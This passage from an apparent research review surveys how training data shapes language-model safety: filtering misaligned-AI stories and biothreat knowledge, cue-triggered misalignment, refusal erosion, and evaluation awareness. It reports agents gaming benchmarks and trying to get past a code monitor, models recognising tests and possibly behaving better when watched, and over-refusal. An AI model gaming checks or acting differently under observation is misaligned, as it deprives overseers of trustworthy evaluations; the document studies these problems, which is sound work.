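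The exclusion rule helped, but it would also have rejected the documents that helped more. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. A list of forbidden terms cannot distinguish such a story from one in which the AI takes the action.

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 scenarios. For the last column, the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

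| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contained | 45% | 34% |
| Removed by blocklist | 31% | 28% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI in the last 9 percent of training | 67% | 42% |
| Extra stories of well-behaved AI throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Removed by blocklist, with extra stories of well-behaved AI throughout | 4% | 7% |

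The model whose training included extra stories of misaligned AI throughout was the worst of the four main models before post-training. Afterwards it did better than both the unfiltered model and the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the explanation proposed for the 4chan posts might apply here too: early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But the model trained on such stories only near the end stayed worse than the unfiltered one, although it was given about a tenth as many of them. Exposure to bad examples is evidently not enough by itself, and nobody has yet explained why the timing matters so much.

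The unfiltered model's score may also look worse than it should. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the two options, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which would pull its score towards 50 percent. They also trained only one model on each dataset, so it is unclear how much chance affected the results.

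Adding the stories of well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 0.49 to 0.45. The stories also did not prevent emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning. Fiction featuring kind AI characters worked much less well than documents about the specific dilemmas in the test, so part of the improvement may come from the close match between training and test.

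### Removing knowledge of biological threats

Helping somebody build a biological weapon takes detailed knowledge, unlike being rude or choosing a selfish option, so a model without that knowledge is of little use to an attacker even if it is willing to help. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out of a model from the start. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats, chosen to be fairly harmless in themselves.

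Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strict version removed every document containing two or more of these terms, or 8.4 percent of about 410 million pretraining documents. A milder version, for the final stage of training, passed such documents to a classifier that could reinstate them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, repeating some of the remaining text to make up for what they had removed.

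WMDP-Bio was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, so the researchers removed every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the strictly filtered one 35 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores in other subjects.

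Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the team also tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text undid one of the leading post-training safeguards, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

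Filtering limits only the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as a competent reader would. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore still help an attacker, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could use the search engine without the model.

### Filtering words instead of documents

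An article on indoor farming might mention salmonella in one sentence. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove the entire article or leave that sentence in. Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology.

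The researchers first labelled a sample of text by looking at which tokens activated medical concepts inside an existing model. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one treatment of the flagged tokens, the new model could still read them but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

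To compare filters, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to become equally good, or equally bad, at predicting medical text:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where the two models have the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000. In other words, the filtered model was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Both figures grew with model size, whereas general quality filters lose their advantage as models and training runs grow.

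The models trained without medical tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores on other subjects did not noticeably change.

A developer would also want the model to decline medical questions politely instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

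They think the placeholder model succeeded because it only had to separate words it had learned to predict from words it had not. This does not work for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult also occur in innocent sentences. Another test fits this explanation. Filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, two subjects the filter had removed together.

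### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues noted that their success seemed to conflict with the experiments on toxic text, and proposed that exclusion works for knowledge but not for propensities. Dangerous technical facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so a model trained without that part doesn't learn them. Rudeness and willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts. A model that has read no abuse can still produce it from ordinary words, and may be worse at recognising what it should avoid.

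One test compared two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from an earlier project by Maini and colleagues. Both had learned to refuse harmful requests, but one had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. That model was only slightly better at withstanding retraining, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of an assistant complying.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe ones, apparently by combining elements of safe images. This happened 23.1 percent of the time when the training images were real rather than synthetic. Including unsafe images in training raised the rate further, so excluding them helped. But later fine-tuning on only safe images also raised the rate, which reduced the benefit.

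Excluding text can also help when the aim is to change a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before post-training and about 6 afterwards. Toxic text also made the untreated Olmo models more toxic. In both cases exclusion had some of the intended effect, but another choice of data did better after post-training.

However, the effect of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* may be cheap to reverse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of that paper's retraining runs would cost about $50 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the text would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Rosati, Carbo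 and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the resistance comes from the missing information at all, based on tests of the same released models.

Document filters also look less effective in the medical experiments. At the largest size, a model trained on filtered documents needed only about 1.5 times as much retraining to recover the medical knowledge as a model whose developers had tried to erase it after pretraining. A model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens needed 13 times as much.

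Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models, which had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting viral sequences and stayed about as good with other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral sequences widened with size, but retraining on the missing sequences closed it for at most about $80 in computing time. Even without retraining, larger filtered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. From the smallest size to the largest, they improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models, presumably because viral proteins follow much the same chemistry as others.

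No experiment has compared unwanted knowledge and unwanted behaviour under the same conditions. The studies differ in model size, filter, post-training and method of attack. The models in *Deep Ignorance* never learned to follow instructions, so it is unknown whether they would have refused biological questions sensibly. In the medical results, the document filter interfered with refusal training, which gives some reason for concern.

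Some material conveys technical knowledge and can also affect a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues note that detailed text on how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when somebody is watching. Removing this text would withhold technical knowledge, but the purpose would be to prevent deceptive behaviour. They suggest combining selective filters with examples of good conduct.

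Exclusion is most promising when the model cannot reconstruct the material from the remaining text and post-training does not require the model to recognise it. The evidence fits this narrower claim better than a strict division between knowledge and behaviour. Specialised laboratory knowledge comes close to meeting both conditions, while toxicity meets neither. Viral proteins partly fail the first condition, and an inspector could not have discovered this by checking that the filter had removed them all.

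### What harm filters remove by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. On labelled test documents, their blocklist caught 98 percent of the ones with the targeted knowledge, but 42 to 56 percent of what it flagged was harmless, depending on the test set. The classifier in their milder filter discarded a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105. If that score is an accurate probability p that the document is dangerous, discarding it is worthwhile when

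p × h > (1 − p) × v

where h is the harm from keeping a dangerous document and v is the value of keeping a harmless one. At a threshold of 0.0105, the two sides are equal when h is about 94 times v. The researchers report no such calculation, but their threshold amounts to treating one missed document as about 94 times as costly as one false rejection.

The milder filter mistakenly discarded a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Mistakes like these had little effect on the general tests, probably because so much other text covers basketball and programming. They would hurt performance more on a subject the corpus barely covers.

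Filters meant to exclude harmful content probably also remove some text about people who already face discrimination. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of about 100,000 English web documents each and identified the people named in them by matching the names to Wikipedia. They ran seven filters and counted how many mentions each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, it removed 3.0 percent of the mentions of women and 1.6 percent of those of men. A profanity classifier removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men, though it removed less than 1 percent for either group.

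Not every filter had this bias. Perspective API, the automatic rater that scored the Olmo models, removed between 0.11 and 0.13 percent of every group. Two quality filters removed far more text and removed men more often than women. A developer would therefore have to measure the imbalance first, but could then reduce it by choosing a different filter.

The counts do not show how many of these removals were mistakes. A harm filter should remove a sentence that degrades an actress, even though this also removes a mention of a woman. But a filter based on a word list will also remove a clinic's advice on sexual health if it contains a listed word. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity. A filtered dataset could therefore meet its specification and still be unfit for a company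 that wants a model to moderate abusive comments.

Outsiders can rarely check how a commercial model's developer filtered harmful content from its training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that few developers released their filters in a form that others could run. The reports for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harm.

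## What tests of the trained model miss

A test of a trained model covers only some uses under some conditions, but the fitness of the training data depends on all the model's uses, so the model can pass even when the data is unfit. This limits an apparent advantage of defining quality as fitness for use, which is that a buyer who cannot see how a developer filtered its data can still test the finished model.

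The 3/n rule for clean samples of documents also applies to a model's answers. In a common test for emergent misalignment, the tester asks the model eight questions a hundred times each. If none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate of misaligned answers to those eight questions is below about 0.4 percent. The questions are not a random sample of what users will ask, so this limit doesn't apply to other questions.

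### Misbehaviour tied to a cue

In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed how much that test can miss. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on recipes in which all the fish dishes contained something poisonous and all the other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

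They also mixed the insecure code from the original experiments with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue in this experiment was a harmless instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions in this and two related experiments.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary test | Test with a cue |
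|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Replacing a tenth of the insecure code with harmless conversations reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to prompts without a cue from about 20 percent to below 0.4 percent, which was enough to hide the problem from the ordinary test. Training on helpful conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, but some of the problem remained.

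The last row of the table corrects the earlier finding that insecure code does no harm if the user asked for it. GPT-4.1 became misaligned when a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, though GPT-4o hardly did (0.3 percent). The sentence calling the assistant evil, which had made insecure code safer to train on, was also only a partial remedy. Harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" brought misaligned answers back, although they had no such effect on the original model.

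How much a cue matters depends on how often users supply it. If a share c of prompts contains the cue and a share r of the answers to those prompts is misaligned, the overall rate is c × r. With the cue in one prompt per thousand and r at 22.3 percent, about one answer in 4,500 is misaligned. A test on 800 randomly chosen real prompts would produce no misaligned answers 84 percent of the time. For a coding assistant, c might be close to 1, in which case almost any realistic test would expose the problem.

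These were small fine-tuning experiments with data chosen to cause trouble, but ordinary data can also create cues by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its post-training data. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in those data, and 85 percent of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unwanted code.

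Such cues can also distort measurements of ability. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14 percent, while another model, Qwen2, was barely affected. A tester who used only one format would have misjudged what Tülu 3 had learned from its training data.

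### Differences that appear after further training

Two models can do equally well on the same tests and still react differently to more training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model that had read 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, which differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining:

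- ordinary web text;
- web text from a different filter;
- writing about how AI should behave;
- mathematical web pages;
- synthetic educational text;
- safety text, in which critiques and revisions follow unsafe draft answers to harmful requests.

All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards the web copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 percent. The two were also within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions.

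Lu and colleagues then trained the copies further and measured what they call refusal erosion:

E = R_before − R_after

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. None of this training was about safety. DPO rewarded helpful answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct arithmetic, which the two copies learned equally well.

| Further training | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text |
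|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO, with a model from another family, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

Of the other four kinds of text, only the synthetic educational text gave clear protection, though unevenly. Training order also mattered. Two further copies were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Across three sets of harmful requests, the average loss was 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first.

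A buyer who compared the web text and the safety text by testing the fine-tuned models would have judged the two datasets equally fit. That judgment is correct if the buyer deploys the model unchanged, but not if the buyer's own engineers later train it for arithmetic. In the fitness formula, the procedure A must include any later training, which the data supplier may know nothing about.

The effect is smaller when the model has already had more training. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a version of the model already trained on 504 billion, the protection under DPO fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, and at 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a small amount of safety text at the end of training may give them little protection. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier's scores showed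 at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. The safety copy seems to have kept a general tendency to refuse, which is less useful than being able to distinguish which requests to refuse.

### Data made to suit the test

A developer can raise a test score by making the training data resemble the test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with strong incentives to do this. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents repeatedly proposed a training method, prepared the data, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and a second model checked their code for forbidden data before each run.

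Chen and colleagues later searched the records of all 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded 39, or 2.4 percent. In ten of these, the agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and none of the ten reached the top three for its fault. In 26 runs, the agent resubmitted a model of unchanged quality to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery". One of these runs reached the top three.

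Chance can inflate the best score even when nobody cheats. Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods per fault and acknowledge that taking the best one biases the result upwards. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would on average be about 5 points too high. A developer who tries many filters and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has the same problem.

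Imitation can also be accidental. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that match a test question in content but not in wording, which the usual searches for copied questions miss. Fine-tuning on these examples raised scores on both matched and unmatched questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Examples that were only on a similar topic did not have this effect.

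Some ways of checking a result are therefore weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues tested each winning method on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising. For deception, this was an entirely different benchmark. For power seeking, it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already using. Spiesberger and colleagues' finding suggests that improvement on those games is weaker evidence of improvement in other situations.

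### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by asking them to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the results don't show whether they make it unprompted or act on it.

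Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested is an unreliable way to tell whether it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Donnelly and colleagues also tried three families of methods for detecting unspoken recognition from a model's internal activity, and none worked reliably.

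Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test. A dataset that teaches honesty could produce the same score as one that teaches a model to recognise honesty tests.

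*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, gives a rough idea of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could lower the measured rate of unsafe behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36 percent instead of 39. If it arose in every episode, the measured rate would be 15 points too low. But the episodes where the model suspected a test may have involved more obvious hazards. In one episode, the model suspected a simulation, considered refusing, guessed that it was supposed to pour the liquid to pass the test, and poured it.

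### Which data caused the result

Even when a test exposes a fault, it does not show which data to remove. Tülu 3's output sometimes contradicts facts about inventions, for example that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Any of the model's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples could be involved.

Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF to narrow the search for the cause of a faulty answer. A language model first describes every training prompt and every training response in ten short phrases each. Given a faulty answer, TURF finds the 1,000 training responses whose descriptions best match the fault, then counts which features recur in their prompts. When Tülu 3 answered a formal question with unwanted code, the feature "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" appeared 831 times among the prompts for the 1,000 matches. This is only a correlation, so confirming a cause requires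 new training runs.

Murray and colleagues did those runs for the inventions. About 250 examples taught the model to correct false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. Removing these examples reduced the false denials, and so did keeping them and adding questions with true premises. Leaving out the larger dataset they came from, which teaches the model to push back against users, lowered the rate further. All of the roughly 250 answers were correct. The problem was that the rest of the mixture didn't balance them, so an inspector checking individual records would have found no errors, and no supplier was obviously at fault.

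### When the result arrives

A trained model can also be tested only after somebody has paid to train it. Chen and colleagues could make about 150 attempts per fault because each took half an hour on one chip, or about 75 hours per fault. If each attempt needed a run as long as the largest in DataComp-LM, 150 attempts would take about 1.1 million hours. Chen and colleagues expect that harder faults will appear only when models work on tasks for days, and that observing them will take many long runs.

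Developers can spend less by testing data on small models, if the faults in those models also appear in larger ones. The winning methods in the Anthropic study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging, but the difference in size between a cheap trial model and a commercial model is much greater. Lu and colleagues' results imply that some differences appear only after a customer trains the model further, when the developer can no longer choose different data.

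### Better tests

Broader tests help with several of these problems. Chen and colleagues found that improvements generalised when they optimised for several benchmarks, but not when they optimised for only one. They also ran open-ended audits, in which another model invents new scenarios and talks to the tested model for up to five turns. The winning methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case. But a broad test may still lack the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training eliminated a model's misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

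Repeating the training run shows whether a good result was luck. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a sentence added to the training data stopped GPT-4.1 from adopting Hitler's persona in only nine of ten runs. If a dataset produces a bad model in one run out of ten, a developer who does three runs will miss the problem 73 percent of the time, and would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Repeating pretraining that many times is not feasible. Repeated runs are also more informative about the data than about the particular model the developer intends to release, which it can test directly.

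Testers can also use the training data to choose test prompts. Murray and colleagues' search tool, SURF, starts from features of Tülu 3's training prompts, such as a demand for a yes-or-no answer or a technical subject. It combines up to five features, has a language model write prompts with them, and scores the replies for a chosen fault. It then favours the features that produced the worst replies. SURF found unwarranted refusals or contradictions in every model the researchers tried, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models. When they reworded the prompts and tried each version 100 times, the faults typically recurred in tens of percent of the replies.

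The same approach could have led a tester from fish recipes to fishing trips. It would have worked less well for the Hitler persona, because the cues that revived it included an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the sentence in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester who has not seen the misaligned data is unlikely to guess such cues. A buyer who receives only the model can borrow features from a public dataset, as Murray and colleagues did for the commercial models, but may miss cues that occur only in the developer's data.

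## Judging fitness when the uses of a model are unknown

A hospital that trains a model to draft discharge letters can list its uses and give each one a weight in the fitness formula. The developer of a general-purpose model chooses the data first and finds out afterwards what people do with the model. If quality is fitness for a use and nobody knows the use, the data might seem to have no quality at all. There are at least five possible answers:

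- Quality is undefined until someone deploys the model.
- Quality is the average result over the expected uses.
- Quality is the result for the worst use in a stated set.
- Quality is the range of uses that the data serve.
- Quality consists of properties, such as accuracy, that are good for almost any use.

### Before anyone deploys the model

Floridi (2013) argues in *Information Quality* that people can judge information only against a purpose. A book of pre-Copernican astronomy is poor information about our galaxy, but may be good evidence of how Ptolemaic astronomy developed. Floridi denies that this is relativism, because the evaluator states the purpose and then examines the book against it. On this view, a dataset whose uses are unknown has a separate quality for each possible use.

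Fitness for use can be judged before a model is deployed. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, calls a scientific model adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way would very likely achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the kind of user, the method and the circumstances. A storm surge model can therefore be adequate for hurricane forecasters even if no forecaster ever runs it.

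Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply the same idea to data. Rain gauges tend to collect too little rain when it is windy. A year of uncorrected readings may give the annual rainfall to within 10 percent, which would be adequate for a meteorologist who needs no more precision than that, but not for one who needs it to within 5 percent. The same readings may become adequate for the second meteorologist if they also have wind records and a reliable formula for the rain lost to wind.

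Judging datasets separately for each use is sometimes enough to choose between them. If one is better than another for every use on the list, the developer can reject the worse one without knowing which use will matter most.

Waiting for deployment would not settle the remaining cases, because by then the developer has paid for the training, and people go on finding new uses. Floridi's example is the British postcode, which can cover up to 100 neighbouring properties because it was designed to help machines sort mail. Insurers now use postcodes to set premiums, and drivers use them to find houses, though they work less well for that than for sorting mail. American Social Security cards carried the notice "For social security purposes not for identification" from 1946 to 1972, but the numbers are now the nearest thing the country has to a national identity number. Floridi therefore thinks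 the 2011 British census was unrealistic in aiming to anticipate what its users would expect.

### One example, several verdicts

Suppose a model trained on dataset A scores 0.9 for tutoring, 0.9 for coding and 0.3 for medical advice, while a model trained on dataset B scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Neither dataset is better for every use, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. One rule in the table uses regret, which is how far a dataset falls short of the best available dataset for a use. A's largest regret is 0.3, for medical advice, and B's is 0.2, for tutoring and coding.

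| Rule | A | B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.67 | A |
| Score for the worst use | 0.3 | 0.6 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.2 | B |
| Number of uses scoring at least 0.5 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Number of uses scoring at least 0.8 | 2 | 0 | A |

The average depends on the weights. If medical advice has a weight of m and the other two uses share the rest, A averages 0.9 − 0.6m and B averages 0.7 − 0.1m, so A scores higher when m is below 0.4. The developer doesn't need to know m exactly. Records from an earlier model might show that between 10 and 30 percent of questions are medical, and A scores higher throughout that range.

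But how often people ask something is a poor measure of how much the answer matters. If 10 percent of questions are medical, B has the higher weighted average if a medical answer matters more than six times as much as any other. Records of past use can also mislead because the choice of data affects later use. People who get bad medical answers from a model trained on A will stop asking, and the falling share of medical questions will then seem to justify choosing A.

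A developer with no records might give every use the same weight. The result then depends on how the uses are listed, so equal weights are not neutral. If medical advice is split into symptoms, medicines and diet, with unchanged scores, dataset B leads by 0.64 to 0.54. If coding is split into three programming languages instead, dataset A leads by 0.78 to 0.68.

Judging a dataset by the use it serves worst requires no weights, and splitting a use into equal parts doesn't change the result. This rule suits a developer who can't rule out that medical advice will become the main use. But the developer has to decide which uses to count. If the list is long enough, every dataset will score close to zero on some use, such as translating Sumerian, and the rule can't rank them. The choice of which uses to remove may then determine which dataset scores best. A developer can declare an intended purpose,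 as the law sometimes requires, but users don't have to keep to it.

The worst-use rule also assumes that scores on different tests are comparable. If the medical questions were easier, A might score 0.75 on them and B 0.85. B would still give the better medical advice, but A would now rank higher, because its worst score would be 0.75 and B's would be 0.7, for tutoring and coding.

Regret is less sensitive to uses that no dataset serves well, since a dataset has little regret where no other does much better. However, it depends on which datasets are available. Suppose a third dataset scores 1.0 for coding and 0 for everything else. It would be useless for a general-purpose model, but it would raise B's largest regret to 0.3, the same as A's.

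All of these rules rank datasets, but the higher-ranked one may still not be good enough. If medical advice is acceptable only at 0.95 or above, neither dataset is fit for it, and B's advantage there is worthless and could even be harmful if patients come to trust a model that is wrong four times in ten. The developer might do better to train on A and have the model decline medical questions. The accuracy required also depends on the user. A doctor who wants possible diagnoses to check may find a model that is right six times in ten useful, but a parent working out a child's dose should not rely on it.

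### Breadth

Floridi distinguishes two kinds of fitness. Purpose-depth is how well information fits its original purpose, and purpose-scope is how easily people can reuse it for new purposes. Ideally information has both, but as with tools, a closer fit to the original purpose sometimes makes reuse harder. He recommends scoring information separately for its producer's purpose and its consumer's purpose, then comparing the scores.

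Nearly all pretraining text is reused in this sense. A web page written to sell shoes or win an argument now helps teach a model to predict text. How well the page sold shoes hardly matters for that purpose, so scope is the more relevant idea for a general-purpose model. But scope is hard to quantify because the number of uses a dataset serves depends on the threshold. In the worked example, B serves more uses at a threshold of 0.5, A serves more at 0.8, and they tie at 0.65. The count also changes if someone splits one use into two.

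A developer can at least avoid choosing the list to suit the data, by selecting the data on some uses and testing on others that outsiders have proposed. This resembles what Parker calls indirect testing. Engineers cannot wait for a nuclear accident to find out whether their model predicts the spread of radioactive material, so they test it on other materials in other places. She warns that success over simple terrain only weakly supports using the model over hills. Similarly, good results in tutoring and coding are little evidence about medical advice, as A shows.

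The possible uses also depend on what later users can do with the data. Bokulich and Parker describe how the Mars rover Curiosity used accelerometers and gyroscopes to keep its balance while driving. Kevin Lewis and colleagues later recalibrated those readings to measure small changes in gravity, and inferred that the rock under the rover was too porous to have lain beneath five kilometres of sediment. A list of uses drawn up before the launch would probably not have included this one, and it was possible only because the researchers could access and correct the readings. In the worked example, a user who can only type questions can't change the model trained on A, but a company that can fine-tune it may be able to raise its medical score well above 0.3.

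### Properties that are good for almost any use

Bokulich and Parker agree that highly accurate, finely detailed data will probably suit a broad range of purposes, which makes such data seem a safe choice when the use is unknown. But they also give cases where less accurate data are adequate or even preferable. A dating method that is off by several million years can still show whether an asteroid struck when the dinosaurs died out, provided the error is the same for both events. Rougher data may also be preferable when somebody needs an answer soon, because they can be quicker to analyse.

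Accuracy was enough to separate the harmful advice datasets from the harmless ones, but correct answers still taught Tülu 3 to deny true facts. A model that has to recognise false claims also needs to see some, preferably with labels. Accuracy is therefore a sensible minimum for text that teaches a model to answer questions, but it doesn't help a developer choose between A and B, since both could consist entirely of true statements. The absence of duplicates, another property that looked safe, has already proved unreliable.

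Relying on such properties is also hard to reconcile with defining quality as fitness for use. *Towards a Contextual Approach to Data Quality* (2020) describes what the philosopher Phyllis Illari calls a "rock-and-a-hard-place" problem: people define quality as fitness for purpose, yet many still think that some aspects of it should not depend on the purpose. In *Information Quality: purpose and dimensions*, Illari proposes sorting the dimensions of quality by what they are properties of. For training data, this would separate properties that can be found by inspecting the records, such as spelling mistakes, from those that also depend on the user, such as relevance.

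People can disagree about quality even when they leave purpose out. In *Information quality, data and philosophy*, Illari and Floridi discuss the checklists that medical bodies use to grade evidence. These usually grade a study by its method alone, with randomised trials at the top, whatever the reader wants to know. The same study often gets different grades from different checklists, and from different people using the same checklist.

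### How mapmakers divided the work

Mapping agencies faced the problem of unknown uses when maps became digital. Paper maps have limited uses, so an agency could imagine its users and set one standard of accuracy for all of them. From 1947, American maps that met the national standard carried a one-line notice saying so. Chrisman points out in *Obtaining Information on Quality of Digital Data* that a standard strict enough to keep out useless maps will also falsely reject maps that have some uses.

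Digital data have more uses, including some the producer never imagined, and can go wrong in more ways. Chrisman argues that stricter standards are a poor response because a mapping agency with a fixed budget would cover less ground. Other agencies would then map the gaps to looser standards, leaving the country with two incompatible standards.

The American committee whose proposal Chrisman describes divided the responsibility instead. Producers do not have to reach any particular level of accuracy, but they must report truthfully what they did and what level they achieved. Users then judge whether the data are fit for their own purposes. Chrisman calls this truth in labelling, after the ingredients lists that replaced "buyer beware" in the food trade. A quality report has five parts:

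- lineage, meaning the sources and everything done to them;
- positional accuracy;
- attribute accuracy, such as whether a road marked as paved is paved;
- logical consistency;
- completeness.

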